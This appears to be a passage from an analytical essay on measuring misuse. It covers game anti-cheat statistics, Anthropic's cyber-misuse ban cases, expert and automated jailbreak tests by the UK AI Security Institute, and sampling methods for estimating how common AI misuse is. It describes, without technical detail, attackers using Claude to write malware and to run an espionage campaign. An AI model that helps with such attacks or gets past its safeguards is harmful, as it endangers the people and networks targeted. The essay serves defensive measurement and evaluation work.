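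August also shows how easy it is to credit the wrong measure. EA began strictly enforcing the security-chip requirement on August 28 and had expected a good result. The rate fell from 4.64% to 3.24% during August, but it reached its lowest point, 2.89%, on August 25, three days before enforcement began (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*). Enforcement can't have caused the fall to that point, although some cheaters may have left early because EA had been displaying warnings for weeks.

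The latest update covers September, the first full month of enforcement. In *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*, Kicevski (2026) reports that the rate stayed between 3.27% and 3.64% and that EA credited new detectors with helping to keep it stable. The rate might have risen without the chip requirement, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

EA also tracks the share of cheat products and sellers that have reported a detection, a failed feature or an outage, or have gone offline entirely. The measure counts a cheat that fails for an afternoon the same as one that closes permanently, and it has been almost useless for following the trend. Since launch, the share has stayed between 91% and 97%. It was 96.3% in November, when about 2% of matches were affected, and 95.5% at the end of June, when the published rate of affected matches was above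 6%.

### How long abusers last

Time-to-action measures something a defender controls more directly. Riot considers its 2024 median of six games about as fast as current technology allows.

Companies measure the time to a ban from different starting points. Riot counts every game a cheater plays before the ban. Respawn has described only the delay between detection and ban, during which some *Apex Legends* cheaters kept playing for up to four hours. A new enforcement system has since cut that delay to as little as one match in some cases. If a cheater played 50 games undetected and was banned one game after detection, Riot's measure would be 51 games and Respawn's would be one.

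Neither measure covers cheaters the company never bans. Suppose a game has 100 cheaters. The company bans 80 of them after six games each, and the other 20 play 200 games each without being caught. The median time-to-action is six games, but the 20 who escape play 4,000 of the 4,480 games with a cheater, or 89%. The median also falls when blatant cheaters become more common, since they get caught sooner and use more accounts.

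Time-to-action is still useful for finding delays that a company can remove. EA used to delay some bans until a scheduled wave, regardless of what the cheater did in the meantime. It now bans a waiting account immediately if its reports, game statistics or number of offences pass certain limits. EA says this has lowered the average time to enforcement, but gives no figure.

An AI company would do better to count harmful answers than days, because an intruder can finish an attack in a few hours. The count should start from the first harmful answer and include any that investigators find only when they review the account's history.

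### What Anthropic's ban cases can show

AI companies publish many ban counts and case studies. Anthropic banned more than twice as many accounts in the second half of 2025 as in the first, which could reflect more abuse, better detection or more users.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives much more detail about 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team included only the banned accounts with enough evidence to classify what the attackers had done, and identified 13,873 actions in total. Attackers used Claude to write malware on two-thirds of the accounts, but on only 54 did they use it to move through a network they had already broken into.

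The team scored each account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, 35 for how much the model could help, and 30 for the actual or potential damage. This is better than counting accounts, because one dangerous attacker can matter more than hundreds of beginners. It is also better than counting techniques. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score, while several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign was dangerous because Claude carried out many of the steps in sequence with little human help.

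The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are becoming more dangerous, but accept that better detection may explain part of the change. Better detection alone could produce a rise this large. Suppose there were 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers in both periods. If Anthropic caught 20% of each group at first, 33% of its cases would be higher-risk. If it then caught 51% of the higher-risk group and still 20% of the low-risk group, the higher-risk share would rise to 56% without any change in the attackers.

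There is some evidence that what attackers ask for has really changed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. But these figures come from the same selected cases and don't include the number of users or the attackers Anthropic missed, so nobody can calculate from them how common such misuse is.

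### The cost of breaking the safeguards

Bug bounties and expert tests measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme, nobody found a complete universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. If successes come at a steady average rate, that result is still consistent with about one success every 1,600 hours. Ten people working full-time could work that many hours in a month.

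A bounty also misses attackers who would rather use or sell a jailbreak than report it. A lack of winning entries may mean that the prize was too small or the rules too strict, and the number of entries can grow simply because more people hear about the programme.

The most quoted figures on the effort experts need to jailbreak a model come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute looked for universal jailbreaks that would make two leading models, released six months apart, help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

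The increase is encouraging, but it comes from only two models, in one of the best-defended subjects. The expert took ten minutes to break the first model with a publicly known weakness, and seven hours to break the second, which required inventing a new jailbreak. The ten minutes don't include the time it took to discover the original weakness. And if the first attacker posts the new jailbreak online, others can copy it in minutes without spending seven hours themselves, until the company blocks it.

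Progress has been uneven too. The institute found most models much easier to break on other subjects, so a company can improve its figure for biology while its models remain easy to misuse for fraud. The institute also found that more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a tester says some companies' recent models take about 30 minutes to break, while others' take five hours.

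Human hours are also becoming a less complete measure of what an attack requires. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers now need to report computing costs and the number of blocked requests as well as their own time. An attack that takes an expert only an hour to set up may still be expensive if it uses up hundreds of accounts. In later tests, the institute often broke GPT-5.6 within hours, but private testers found no severe jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra.

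Even a perfect measure of difficulty wouldn't show how much misuse succeeds. If the time needed for a jailbreak doubles but three times as many people try, successful misuse may still increase.

### Estimating how common misuse is

To find out whether it is gaining ground, a company would have to estimate prevalence, the share of all conversations or accounts that are abusive, including those its safeguards missed. No AI laboratory is known to publish such an estimate for deliberate misuse, though some may have one internally.

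The simplest method is to have people review conversations chosen at random, but rare misuse requires a very large sample. If one conversation in 10,000 is abusive, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none at all. The table shows what a company could conclude if its sample contained exactly the expected number, allowing five minutes to review each conversation:

| Conversations read | Abusive ones found | Range for the true share (95% confidence) | Reviewers' time |
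|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.056% | 830 hours |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% to 0.018% | 8,300 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.008% to 0.012% | 83,000 hours |

Suppose misuse halves the following year. With samples of 100,000, the company would expect to find five abusive conversations instead of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With samples of a million, it would expect 50 instead of 100 and could be confident that misuse had fallen. But reading a million conversations would take nearly 50 people a full year.

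A company can save time by reading a larger share of the conversations its classifier flags, then adjusting for this in the estimate. Suppose the classifier flags 10,000 of a million conversations. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and find 16 abusive ones, which suggests about 80 among the 10,000. They also read 8,000 of the other 990,000 and find none, but those 990,000 could still contain about 370 abusive conversations, more than four times as many as the flagged group. Most of the uncertainty is about misuse the classifier misses, so the company can't save much time on that part of the sample.

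A language model could read all million conversations, but its mistakes would matter far more than sampling error. If the model flags a share q of conversations, catches a share r of the abusive ones and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then:

prevalence = (q − f) / (r − f)

If q is 0.11%, r is 99% and f is 0.10%, prevalence is about 0.01%. If f is really 0.11%, prevalence is zero. The company would have to know the model's false positive rate to within about a thousandth of a percentage point, so people would still need to check what it flags.

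Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly label one harmless conversation in 10,000 as abusive, they double the estimate in this example. A second reviewer should check every conversation labelled abusive, and the company could publish clear and doubtful cases separately instead of combining them as EA does.

Sampling whole accounts would catch abuse that attackers spread over several conversations, as the group in Yemen did, but it would also mean reading more of each person's private messages. The company could limit the intrusion by removing names and contact details first, hiding the account from reviewers, deleting the sample after a fixed period and publishing only totals. It would need to decide in advance what reviewers should do if they find an imminent threat to someone's life. The sample would still exclude customers whose data the company has promised not to keep, so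 the company should also publish their share of its traffic.

To follow the trend, the company should also apply any new definition or detector to the previous period, as EA did for its new calculation. Otherwise better detection will look like more misuse. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, it has to make the comparison before the old ones are deleted.

Random sampling works best for fairly common misuse, such as scams, malware and propaganda. If three conversations in a billion seek serious help with a pathogen, a sample of a million has only a 0.3% chance of including one. For misuse this rare, a company has to rely on investigations and tests of its safeguards, because finding no cases in a random sample is almost no evidence that there are none.
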